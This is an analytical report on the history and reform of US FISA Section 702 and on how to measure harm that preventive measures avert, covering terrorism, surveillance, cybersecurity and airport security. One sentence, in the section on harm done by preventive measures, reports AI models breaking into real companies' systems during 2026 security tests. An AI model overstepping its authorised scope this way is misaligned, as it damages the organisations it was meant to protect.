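Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been abused, reformed and extended, and has expired. The government has published figures for much of this history. Congress passed the section in 2008 to replace a temporary law, which had followed a secret programme that President Bush ordered after September 11. It allows intelligence agencies to make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules once a year rather than issuing an order for each target.

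The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search what it holds using an American's name, phone number or email address, without a warrant. Critics call this a "backdoor search", because the FBI would normally need a court order to collect the American's messages directly.

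The law was never meant only to counter terrorism. Even Goitein (2026), a leading critic, describes it in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* as a response to "international terrorism and other foreign threats". Using the law against Russian hackers is therefore not mission creep, but using it to look into domestic protesters would be, even if the rules allowed it.

*Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) recounts that in 2022 the surveillance court reported about 278,000 improper searches by the FBI. The FBI has admitted searching for information about people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also lists searches for information about members of Congress, 19,000 donors to a political campaign, and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police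 chief.

These searches were abuse, because agents had no adequate reason to expect foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. But many of them, like mission creep, happened because searching was too easy. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out. After the FBI reversed the default, searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second half. The new default explains only part of the drop. PCLOB notes that a single user, looking for possible victims of Russian hackers, accounted for almost all of the searches in the first half.

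### The 2024 reforms

Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024 with stricter rules for the FBI. An agent now needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer before searching the data for an American, and must write down the specific facts that justify the search. Searches for politicians and journalists need the deputy director's approval. The Justice Department audits every search for an American within 180 days, and agents who repeatedly make careless searches can lose access to the data. The law also bans searches only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. Critics also wanted to require a warrant, but an amendment to do so failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

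PCLOB gives the following figures for searches that used Americans' details. Each year runs from December to November for the FBI.

| Year | FBI | Other agencies combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's searches fell by 95% between 2022 and 2024. They rose by about a third in 2025 but were still 87% below the number in 2023.

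The quality of the searches also seems to have improved. In the first year after the reforms, the Justice Department found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules. But the department suggested that agents, who were running fewer searches, might be avoiding justified ones because of the paperwork, fatigue from constant audits, and fear of discipline for simple mistakes. It had also heard that some agents were reading through the data by hand instead of searching it.

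These agents have the opposite incentive to the banks that file too many reports, because an agent is more likely to get into trouble for searching than for not searching. The reforms probably prevented many improper searches and some useful ones, but nobody has measured how many of each.

"Sensitive" searches, which concern political, media or religious figures and organisations, rose from 227 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to "significant operational need" and to staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but said it had not formally studied the reason. The total doesn't distinguish suspects from possible victims of foreign spies, so the increase justifies questions but is weak evidence of abuse.

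Searches made only for evidence of a crime rose from 114 to 1,081, but all 1,081 were for legal disclosure, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. For example, the FBI has to search its files because prosecutors must look for material that could help a defendant. ODNI also reports that in 2023, 2024 and 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data unless it considered them a threat to national security. On this measure, there has been no mission creep into domestic crime.

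Congress made the clearest expansion in the 2024 law, which added international drug trafficking to the subjects on which the agencies may collect intelligence. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused the first rules for this collection because they would probably have brought in a lot of information about Americans' drug crimes that was not needed to protect the country from foreign traffickers. It approved a revised version in April. Generally, only the NSA and CIA can search the raw drug data, and the government told the court that extra limits on sharing it would prevent it from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control".

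The NSA also checks foreigners applying to travel to the United States against Section 702 data. It used to look only for links to terrorism, but in 2024 it got the court's approval to look for drug trafficking as well. The agency told PCLOB that this had helped it find links to "a myriad of transnational criminal activity", which sounds considerably broader than drugs. Congress openly approved the move from terrorism to drugs, but any further move to crime in general would be mission creep.

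### A watchdog with one member

PCLOB published its report on 2 April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. It found that the programme was highly valuable and that the reforms seemed to be working. It noted that 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. It also described an American terrorist whom the FBI stopped in 2023, less than a month after first identifying him and searching for him in the data. Unusually for a civil liberties watchdog, PCLOB worried that agents might now be searching too little.

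Critics dismissed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) report backing Section 702 powers. The board normally has five members, but President Trump had removed the three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology who called it "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, objected that it omitted a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy, which the board had covered in a classified part of its 2023 report.

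The objection to the report's independence is fair, because a full board approved the project in December 2024 but no full board voted on the result. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the Justice Department's inspector general and the surveillance court also concluded in 2025 that the FBI's searches were improving. The members' absence matters more for what the report might have left out, such as the secret interpretation, which outsiders can't check.

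The Cato Institute (2026) is also concerned that in May 2025 the FBI closed the internal audit office whose work had exposed the 278,000 improper searches. According to PCLOB, the office moved into another division and kept its function and its seven auditors. Both accounts could be true, and the auditors may well be less independent in the new division. The loss is less serious than it would have been in 2020, because the Justice Department now also checks every recorded search.

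### How Section 702 expired

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 has always had one. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without changes and in 2018 with some new limits. In 2024, House Speaker Mike Johnson cut the usual five-year renewal to two years to win more votes.

Congress later moved the next deadline from 20 April 2026 to 12 June. Democratic support for the law then collapsed over an unrelated dispute after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In early June, seven Republican senators joined the Democrats to block an extension, CBS News reported in *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The law expired on 12 June.

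Surveillance under Section 702 continued after its repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March. Companies still have to hand over data, and the law still protects them from being sued for it. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

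After that, the government would generally have to persuade a judge that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. It used such orders against an estimated 606 targets in 2025, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. The court could not handle hundreds of thousands of individual applications, so most of the collection would have to stop unless the government found another legal basis for it.

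### How much a sunset clause helps

Section 702 shows that a deadline can give reformers leverage. Supporters of the law accepted new limits in 2018 and 2024 partly because they needed votes to keep it. But the sunset clause doesn't fully explain the fall in FBI searches. The FBI changed its default in 2021 and in 2023 began requiring written reasons before a search, and searches had halved before the 2024 law. Pressure from the surveillance court and the Justice Department probably mattered at least as much, though the coming deadline may have made the FBI more willing to change.

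Renewals can also expand a power. The same 2024 law that restricted the FBI extended the power to drug trafficking and widened the definition of companies that must help to include almost any service provider with access to communications equipment. The Justice Department promised to apply the wider definition only to one kind of technology company and says it has done so, but a later administration could legally apply it more broadly.

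A sunset clause works poorly if the legislature doesn't use the deadline to judge the power. Congress let Section 702 expire after a quarrel over an appointment. It had received a favourable review, but many members had reason to distrust it. The expiry then removed much of the pressure to decide. A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no apparent rush. Letting existing orders continue is sensible, because otherwise a political accident could cut off the agencies' collection overnight. But nine months of continued collection is long enough for a deadline to lose most of its force.

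The Patriot Act's power to demand business records is a more extreme example. It expired in March 2020 but still applies to investigations that began before then, and to offences that began or occurred before then. In 2025, the government used it to collect an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, up from 63,260 in 2024 and 5,421 in 2023. *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702* (2026), from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, calls this exception a loophole. The 2025 total came from only three court orders, down from eight in 2024, and counts everyone in contact with a target, so the increase shows how much a single order can gather rather than more frequent use. Even so, an expired power should not be able to gather more every year, and a firm end date for old cases would prevent that.

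In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the plan, many of which want a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

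The main argument against warrants is that agents often search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to get one. As a compromise, Marquis suggests letting agents search freely but requiring a court order to read the results. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), only 28% of the FBI's searches that year returned any data. The compromise would therefore have required at most about 2,100 orders in 2025, instead of 7,413. That is still several times the number of people the government targets with individual orders, but a court with more judges could handle that many.

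Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of Section 702, wants Congress to act before January. He expects "a very different 702" if it waits.

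## Measuring harm that did not happen

When Congress let Section 702 expire, it had exact figures for how often the FBI searched the data but none for how many attacks the searches had prevented. Averted harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the preventive measure (the counterfactual).

Suppose a town has 10 burglaries in the year after it installs street lights and would have had 15 without them, so the lights prevented five. The police can count the 10, but they have to estimate the 15, perhaps from a similar town that did not install lights. No such comparison exists for nuclear terrorism, because no similar country did nothing about it, or for a delay in training an AI model, because we can't observe what would have happened without the delay.

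### Quiet years

Even a long period without attacks puts only a loose upper limit on how often they occur. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of having none in n years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper confidence limit on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. Twenty years without an attack are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.15 a year, or about one attack every seven years. It would take about 300 years without an attack to show, at the same confidence level, that attacks occur less than once a century.

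Showing that a particular measure prevented attacks is harder still. Suppose that attacks would otherwise come once every ten years on average, and that a new programme either halves the rate or does nothing. The chance of twenty years without an attack is 37% if the programme works and 14% if it doesn't. Even after twenty such years, someone who initially gave the programme a 50% chance of working should be only about 73% sure that it works.

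The United States has had no attack as deadly as that of 11 September in the 25 years since. It had none in the 25 years before either, when it spent far less on prevention. The threat may also have changed for other reasons. If al-Qaeda lost its ability to organise large attacks because it lost its bases in Afghanistan, anyone who judged prevention by counting the years without such an attack would wrongly give airport screeners some of the credit.

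### The 54 plots

Foiled plots seem easier to measure because the plots themselves did happen. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a House committee that surveillance had stopped more than 50 plots, according to DVIDS's *NSA Chief*, a US military news report. He was defending two programmes that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had just exposed. One was Section 702, and the other used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies.

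The NSA soon settled on 54 as the number of terror cases its surveillance had prevented. In the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall objected that the phone records seemed to have played little or no role in most of the cases. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, read the classified list and agreed. He complained that supporters kept crediting the phone records with the successes of Section 702, according to the transcript of the committee's July hearing, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security*.

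By October Alexander was more careful, saying in his *Opening Statement of GEN Keith B. Alexander, Director, NSA* (2013) that the agency's programmes had "contributed to understanding and disrupting 54 terror related events", 25 of them in Europe and 13 related to the United States. A programme can contribute to understanding an event without preventing anything. When Leahy then questioned him, Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots. His deputy had testified that terrorist activity would have continued without the phone records in only one case, and Alexander thought the number was two. The national security blog emptywheel reproduces the exchange in *The Scandal of Lying about "Thwarted" "Plots" Started 4 Years Ago*. The Washington Times (2013) reported Alexander's answer as an admission that officials had vastly overstated the programme's success.

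The best-known case involved several thousand dollars sent to the Somali group al-Shabaab, not a plot to attack anyone in the United States. In 2007 the NSA used the phone records to connect an extremist in East Africa with a number in San Diego. The FBI opened an investigation, and in 2013 a jury convicted Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver who had sent the money, and three other men of supporting al-Shabaab. Stopping the money may have saved lives in Somalia, but nobody can say how many. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the collection of phone records had been unlawful. It added that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case.

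The New America Foundation, a think tank, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda. Most began with an informant, a local tip or a targeted intelligence operation, according to the study's summary, reproduced by Lawfare, a national security law website. Phone records had started at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four people.

A critic writing for Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". It has at least one serious weakness, because it relied on court records and news coverage (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little*, 2014), and prosecutors have good reason to keep secret surveillance out of court. Its count of people charged in America also leaves out the 41 events abroad on Alexander's list.

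Plot counts can be too low as well as too high. They don't include people who give up the idea of an attack because they expect the NSA to read their messages.

### When the police supply the bomb

In a list of foiled plots, every arrest counts as an attack averted. That is reasonable for the arrest of Najibullah Zazi, who trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan, made explosives and drove to New York in September 2009 to bomb the subway. It is much more doubtful for arrests made in stings, in which undercover agents or paid informants pose as accomplices and often supply a fake weapon.

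In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, for trying to bomb synagogues and shoot down military aircraft. An informant had proposed targets, provided the fake bombs and offered the leader, James Cromitie, $250,000. The judge who sentenced Cromitie to 25 years said that only the government could have made a terrorist out of him, and she later ordered the release of all four men. In *Illusion of Justice*, Human Rights Watch (2014) found that informants played an active part in the plot in almost 30% of the federal terrorism convictions it reviewed.

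Defenders of stings can point to Mohamed Osman Mohamud. In 2010, aged 19, he dialled a number he believed would set off a van bomb beside a crowd at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. The bomb was a fake built by the FBI, but he had shown he was willing to kill hundreds of people, and a real terrorist group might have found him before the FBI did.

That is a good reason to convict him, but measuring the harm averted requires estimating how likely he was to get a real bomb. Suppose the FBI runs 20 stings a year, and each suspect, left alone, has a 5% chance of obtaining explosives and, if he gets them, a 50% chance of carrying out an attack. The 20 arrests avert half an attack a year on average, but a count of foiled plots would be 20. The stings could still be worthwhile if the attacks would kill many people. The 5% is a guess, though, and the FBI can't improve it by leaving willing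 bombers alone to see what they do.

### American phone records, case by case

A more careful method is to check in individual cases whether the power changed the outcome. PCLOB, the watchdog that reviewed Section 702 in 2026, did this for the bulk phone records in 2014, when it had all five members. Its chairman summarises the work in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The board had classified briefings, inspectors' reports and a demonstration of the system, and the intelligence agencies checked its facts.

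An analyst could search the records only after one of 22 designated officials found reasonable grounds to link a phone number to terrorism. The system then listed every number in contact with that one, every number in contact with those, and, until the rules changed, the contacts of that second group too. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

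The programme did give investigators extra leads on the contacts of known suspects, though the FBI could get most of them by other means. It could also show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved time in an emergency. The board did not think these benefits justified collecting everyone's call records.

Two of the five members disagreed with the majority about the programme's value, as two later members recall in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*. One of the dissenters, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme can't be judged simply by whether it has already stopped an unknown attack. The 3/n rule supports her argument, since even if the phone records had been decisive once every three years on average, there would still have been about a 10% chance of no such case in seven years. But besides the lack of successes, the majority found that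 the programme mostly duplicated what the FBI was already doing, which is a reason to expect few successes in future.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA obtained those within two steps of an approved number. The new system is unusually easy to assess. It produced 15 intelligence reports, and only two contained information the FBI didn't already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one of the two and took no further action. The other report led the FBI to open an investigation.

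The system cost more than $100 million over three years, according to PCLOB. That is nearly $7 million per report, or $50 million per report that contained new information. The NSA also kept receiving records it had no right to hold, and it shut the system down in 2019. Checking whether the FBI already had the information is much easier than determining whether an attack would have happened. A report that told the FBI nothing new could hardly have prevented an attack, although new information may also turn out to be useless.

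### Britain's bulk powers

Two years after the American board's report, a British review reached a very different conclusion about similar-sounding powers. David Anderson, the lawyer who later became Prevent's interim commissioner, was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, examined four powers that Parliament was about to write into a new law:

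- bulk interception, which collects the communications of people abroad, often from internet cables
- bulk acquisition, which obtains records of calls and messages, but not their content, from phone and internet companies
- bulk equipment interference, or large-scale hacking of devices
- bulk personal datasets, which are large databases mostly about people of no interest to the agencies

Anderson's team studied about 60 cases and questioned about 85 intelligence officials. It read the reports that analysts had written at the time and asked in each case whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Because Anderson knew that a few success stories would not establish a power's overall value, he also asked for internal documents, including any that damaged the agencies' case, and received them without deletions.

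He found a proven operational case for three of the powers. For bulk hacking, which the agencies had never used, he found a "distinct" case that was not yet proven. He concluded that in most of the cases he studied, no other method could have achieved the same result.

Some of Anderson's examples are persuasive because so few steps separate the surveillance from the outcome. After kidnappers took hostages in Afghanistan, analysts at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, located them within 72 hours. The content of intercepted messages then showed that the hostages were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that one or more would otherwise have died. In another case, GCHQ used intercepted data to sort through about 1,600 leads after terrorist attacks in France. Asking foreign phone companies about each lead would have taken much longer,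 so the data clearly saved time, but it is harder to tell whether it saved anyone's life.

### Why the two reviews disagree

Anderson accepted the American board's finding but argued that it did not apply to Britain, because the powers were different. The American programme held call records without locations, and analysts could use them only to trace the contacts of suspected terrorists. In 2012 they started these searches from about 300 phone numbers. British analysts could run more complex searches for more purposes, and in 2015 MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use the data.

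Anderson and the American board hardly disagree about bulk interception. Anderson considered it very similar to Section 702, which the board also rated highly. The board's view of Section 702 also shows that a surveillance programme could pass its test.

The only real disagreement between the two reviews is over phone records, which were also judged by different criteria. The board looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Anderson asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to any stage of intelligence work, including deciding which leads to drop, and he counted work against spies and weapons smugglers. By his criteria, showing that a foreign plot had no American connection could have been a success for the American programme, but the board gave it little weight.

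It is hard to say how much of the gap the different questions explain. Anderson found that the British phone data had helped to disrupt terrorist operations and save lives, which would have satisfied the American board as well. But the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't apply the board's test to his cases. The figure of 20,042 applications doesn't resolve this, because it measures how often MI5 used the data rather than how often the data made a difference.

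The British civil liberties group Liberty (2016) objected to almost every part of the review. A minister had promised in writing that it would consider whether the powers were necessary, but Anderson assessed their "utility", a much lower standard. He asked the agencies to supply the framework for judging their own claims. He had two months, while the American board had taken more than six to review a single programme. Two of his three advisers were former senior officials of GCHQ and the National Crime Agency. He had also already praised bulk interception in 2015.

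The objection about necessity is only partly fair. Anderson avoided the word but did look for alternatives, which is a large part of what necessity means. He did not compare the powers with different uses of the money, such as hiring more police, and admitted he lacked the evidence to do so. He also refused to do a formal cost-benefit analysis, because he doubted that anyone could put a price on the fear and division that terrorism causes. His review can therefore show that the powers worked, but not that they were worth their cost.

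Liberty's best argument is that Anderson ignored an alternative, in which equipment on a cable picks out the messages of known targets and discards everything else before storing it. This would protect privacy much better, and might have been enough in some of his cases. But it would not help when a new suspect appears and investigators want to know whom the suspect contacted last month. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which Anderson cites, concluded that nothing could fully replace bulk collection for this purpose, because investigators can search past communications only if someone recorded them.

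### How many attacks a measure must stop

Break-even analysis calculates how much harm a measure would have to avert to justify its cost. Readers then judge whether that amount is plausible, so no one has to estimate the harm actually averted. Under the decision rule from the argument for acting first, a measure is worthwhile if p × r × L > c, so the break-even value of p is c / (r × L).

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used break-even analysis to assess American homeland security spending. They estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more than before the 2001 attacks. They assumed that the older security measures prevented half of all losses from terrorism and that the extra spending prevented another 45%, which they considered generous. A car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times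 Square in 2010 might do $100 million of damage. The extra spending would break even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The same calculation with larger losses gives these figures:

| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Car bomb in Times Square | 1,667 |
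| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 |
| $200 billion | Attacks of 11 September | 0.8 |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in a large city | 0.03 |

Critics can object that the spending was not mainly meant to stop car bombs. A rate of one nuclear attack every 30 years would be enough to justify all of it. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since the first one exploded, but that record doesn't rule out such a rate, because by the 3/n rule it could be as high as one attack every 27 years.

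In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller tried to show that the real chance is far lower by listing 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome to build and use a nuclear bomb. If the group has an even chance of overcoming each one, its chance of success is less than one in a million, and if it has a one in three chance at each, about one in 3.5 billion. But multiplying the chances assumes that the obstacles are independent. A group with help from a corrupt general might get past ten of them at once, so the true figure could be thousands of times higher and still be very small.

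A better reply to the nuclear objection concerns r. Most of the $75 billion went on things like airport screening, border control and policing, which are unlikely to stop 45% of nuclear attacks. If they stopped 1%, the spending would break even only if three nuclear attacks would otherwise occur every two years. A planner worried about nuclear terrorism should instead calculate the break-even point for guarding uranium and plutonium.

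The method is most useful for comparing individual measures. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, and that air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights, cost $180 million per life saved. Both figures depend on guesses about how many hijackings each measure would stop. But the guess about the marshals would have to be too low by a factor of more than 200 to reverse the ranking.

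### Natural experiments and proxy measures

When a government introduces a measure on a certain date, or in some places before others, researchers can estimate what would have happened without it by comparing those periods or places, without running an experiment. Such studies are extremely rare in counterterrorism. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) reviewed the evidence in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* for the Campbell Collaboration, which assembles evidence on social programmes. Among more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, they found only seven studies that evaluated a counterterrorism measure with even moderate rigour.

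Airport screening was the clearest success. Hijackings fell sharply after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. There had been dozens a year around the world, so researchers had enough cases to detect a change. But other kinds of hostage-taking seem to have increased, so a study that counted only hijackings would have overstated the harm averted. The review found no clear benefit from fortifying embassies or from punishing hijackers more harshly. Military retaliation, such as the American bombing of Libya in 1986, appeared to increase terrorism in the short run.

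Seven studies are too few to show that other measures fail. Most of them used the same kind of data on international attacks, and none examined modern surveillance. The review's more important finding is that governments had spent enormous sums while making almost no attempt to learn what worked.

A natural experiment may also give strong evidence about the wrong outcome. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government put police outside every Jewish institution in the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found about 75% fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks than on others. This is convincing evidence that the guards reduced car theft on those blocks, but terrorist bombings were much too rare for anyone to say whether the guards prevented one.

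Agencies therefore often measure proxies instead, meaning things they believe are connected with averted harm. One proxy is the result of a realistic test. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled fake weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. This is strong evidence that screening was bad at finding weapons, though it might still have deterred attackers who didn't know how bad it was.

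The number of arrests, intelligence reports or database searches is a much worse proxy, because an agency can increase it without making anyone safer. At the time of Anderson's review, just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used data from bulk interception. Analysts therefore relied on the data, but they would also have done so if it were merely the most convenient source.

### Learning from frequent attacks

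Prevention is easier to measure for cyberattacks than for terrorism because cyberattacks are far more common. Suppose 2% of companies a year are hit by ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. An agency takes 10,000 companies and sends warnings to a randomly chosen half. If the warnings halve the risk, the agency should see about 50 attacks among the warned companies and 100 among the others within a year, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A country with one major terrorist attack every ten years would need 1,000 years to record 100 attacks.

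*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric and colleagues, reports an experiment of this kind, run in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that let attackers read secrets from websites' computers. The researchers randomly divided operators who had not yet fixed the flaw into two groups. They warned one group at once and the other more than a week later, so that nobody went without a warning for long. Before the second group was warned, 39.5% of the first group fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second. The warning therefore explains about a third of the repairs in the first group, and the rest would have happened anyway.

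Official figures usually lack such a comparison. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns organisations whose equipment has flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. It sent 1,754 warnings in 2023 and found that in 852 cases the owner later fixed, protected or disconnected the equipment. If the proportion from the Heartbleed experiment applied here, the warnings would have caused only about 270 of those changes. The true share could be higher or lower, and CISA could find out by delaying a random sample of its less urgent warnings for a few days.

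The agency also warns organisations when it learns that intruders have entered their networks but have not locked any files. It sent 2,131 of these warnings in 2024. Some would not have prevented an attack, because the intruders would have given up or failed anyway, or because the warning would have arrived too late. If a quarter of the intrusions would have led to an attack, and half of the warnings arrived in time, the warnings saved about $530 million at a loss of $2 million per attack. Assuming that every warning prevented an attack would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion. Withholding these warnings as an experiment would be indefensible, because the danger is immediate. CISA could instead compare organisations it reached within hours with those it reached after several days.

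CISA's list of flaws that federal agencies must fix by a deadline has attracted more study. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. This comparison probably exaggerates the list's effect, because CISA lists flaws that criminals are already exploiting, and many owners would hurry to fix those anyway.

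Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which must meet the deadlines, were 56% more likely to do so than other organisations. This is better evidence, because both groups faced the same flaws. But federal agencies may already have been quicker before the order took effect in November 2021, so a good study would also compare the two groups before and after that date. CISA's own figures suggest a modest effect. In 2023 it reported that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on equipment connected to the internet.

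Faster repairs are only a proxy for fewer break-ins. An attacker may get in before CISA lists the flaw, or switch to a different flaw after the repair. Researchers could test whether faster repairs reduce break-ins by comparing organisations that repaired quickly with those that repaired slowly, but many victims never report break-ins, and organisations that repair quickly tend to be better defended in other ways.

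Even a perfect study of ordinary ransomware would provide little evidence about the rarest attacks. Most criminals look for easy victims, so patching a known flaw may be enough to send them elsewhere. A government planning to shut down a power grid has a particular target and may have kept secret a flaw that nobody else has discovered, so defenders cannot patch it.

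## Harm done by the preventive measure itself

A measure that prevents harm can also cause it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door helped cause the disaster even though hijacking was a real threat and nobody had mistaken a harmless passenger for a hijacker.

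Unlike harm from a false positive, this kind of harm can occur even when officials judge the threat correctly. More accurate passenger screening would not have saved anyone on the Germanwings flight.

A preventive measure can cause harm in three ways. People may avoid it by doing something more dangerous, as when migrants turn to informal networks after a bank drops their remittance company. The measure may fail or cause damage, as when AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. And if many organisations rely on one safeguard, a single fault can affect all of them at once.

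### Air security and road deaths

Flying is much safer than driving, so a security measure that moves travellers from planes to cars will kill some of them. After September 2001, Americans flew less and more of them died on the roads. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) reported an early estimate by three Cornell economists that 1,200 people died in the following months because they drove instead of flying. The economists later estimated that the total could be as high as 2,300.

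One of them, Garrick Blalock, told the newspaper that people were either afraid to fly or discouraged by "security hassles". Only the deaths due to the hassles count against the security measures. But the fear and the new checks began at about the same time, so we can't tell from the total how many deaths each caused. Driving increased more in states closer to New York, after allowing for how much highway each state had. This suggests that fear played a part.

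*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) estimated the effect of screening on passenger numbers by comparing airports that began checking luggage for explosives on different dates. Kennedy Airport in New York started in late October 2002, while Atlanta started around the end of the year. If passenger numbers fell at Kennedy in the last quarter of 2002 but not in Atlanta, a nationwide fear of flying can't explain the difference. The economists made this comparison across the country, using a sample of one ticket in ten from 1999 to 2003.

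To check whether something else, such as building work, had driven passengers away from Kennedy in the same months, the economists also counted passengers who were only changing planes there. These passengers took the same flights, but nobody screened their bags at Kennedy, and their numbers did not fall.

Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6% overall and 9% at the 50 busiest airports. The drop was about 16% for trips from those 50 airports that were under 500 miles, short enough for driving to be a realistic alternative. Replacing private passenger screeners with government employees had little effect.

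The estimate of road deaths is much weaker. A 6.3% decline meant 3.2 million fewer air trips in the last quarter of 2002, with an average of 2.7 flights each. The economists multiplied these missing flights by a ratio from their work on road deaths after the attacks, 15 extra deaths for every million fewer flights. This gives about 129 deaths in the quarter, which they call a very rough approximation.

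The estimate of road deaths is probably too high. It applies the decline in air travel to all of the quarter's passengers, although 33 of the 50 busiest airports had not started screening bags by 19 November. The ratio of deaths to lost trips also looks too large. In 2002 there were about 1.5 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. At that rate, about 117 people would have died if each of the 3.2 million lost trips had become a solo drive of 2,430 miles, the typical round trip in the data. Many travellers must instead have stayed at home, taken a train or shared a car.

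The security writer Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes a claim that airport security causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year. This looks like a quarterly estimate of 129 deaths multiplied by four. But the study behind that estimate could not measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003, because by then no airports without screening remained for comparison. The economists who conducted it expected passengers to return gradually as airports made the checks more convenient.

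However, their method misses any burden that all airports introduced at once, such as asking passengers to arrive two hours early. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* simulated how travellers on certain routes would respond to longer checks, and found that airlines' share of travellers fell from 49% with ten-minute inspections to 32% with two-hour ones. The total burden of security may therefore have deterred many more people than baggage screening did.

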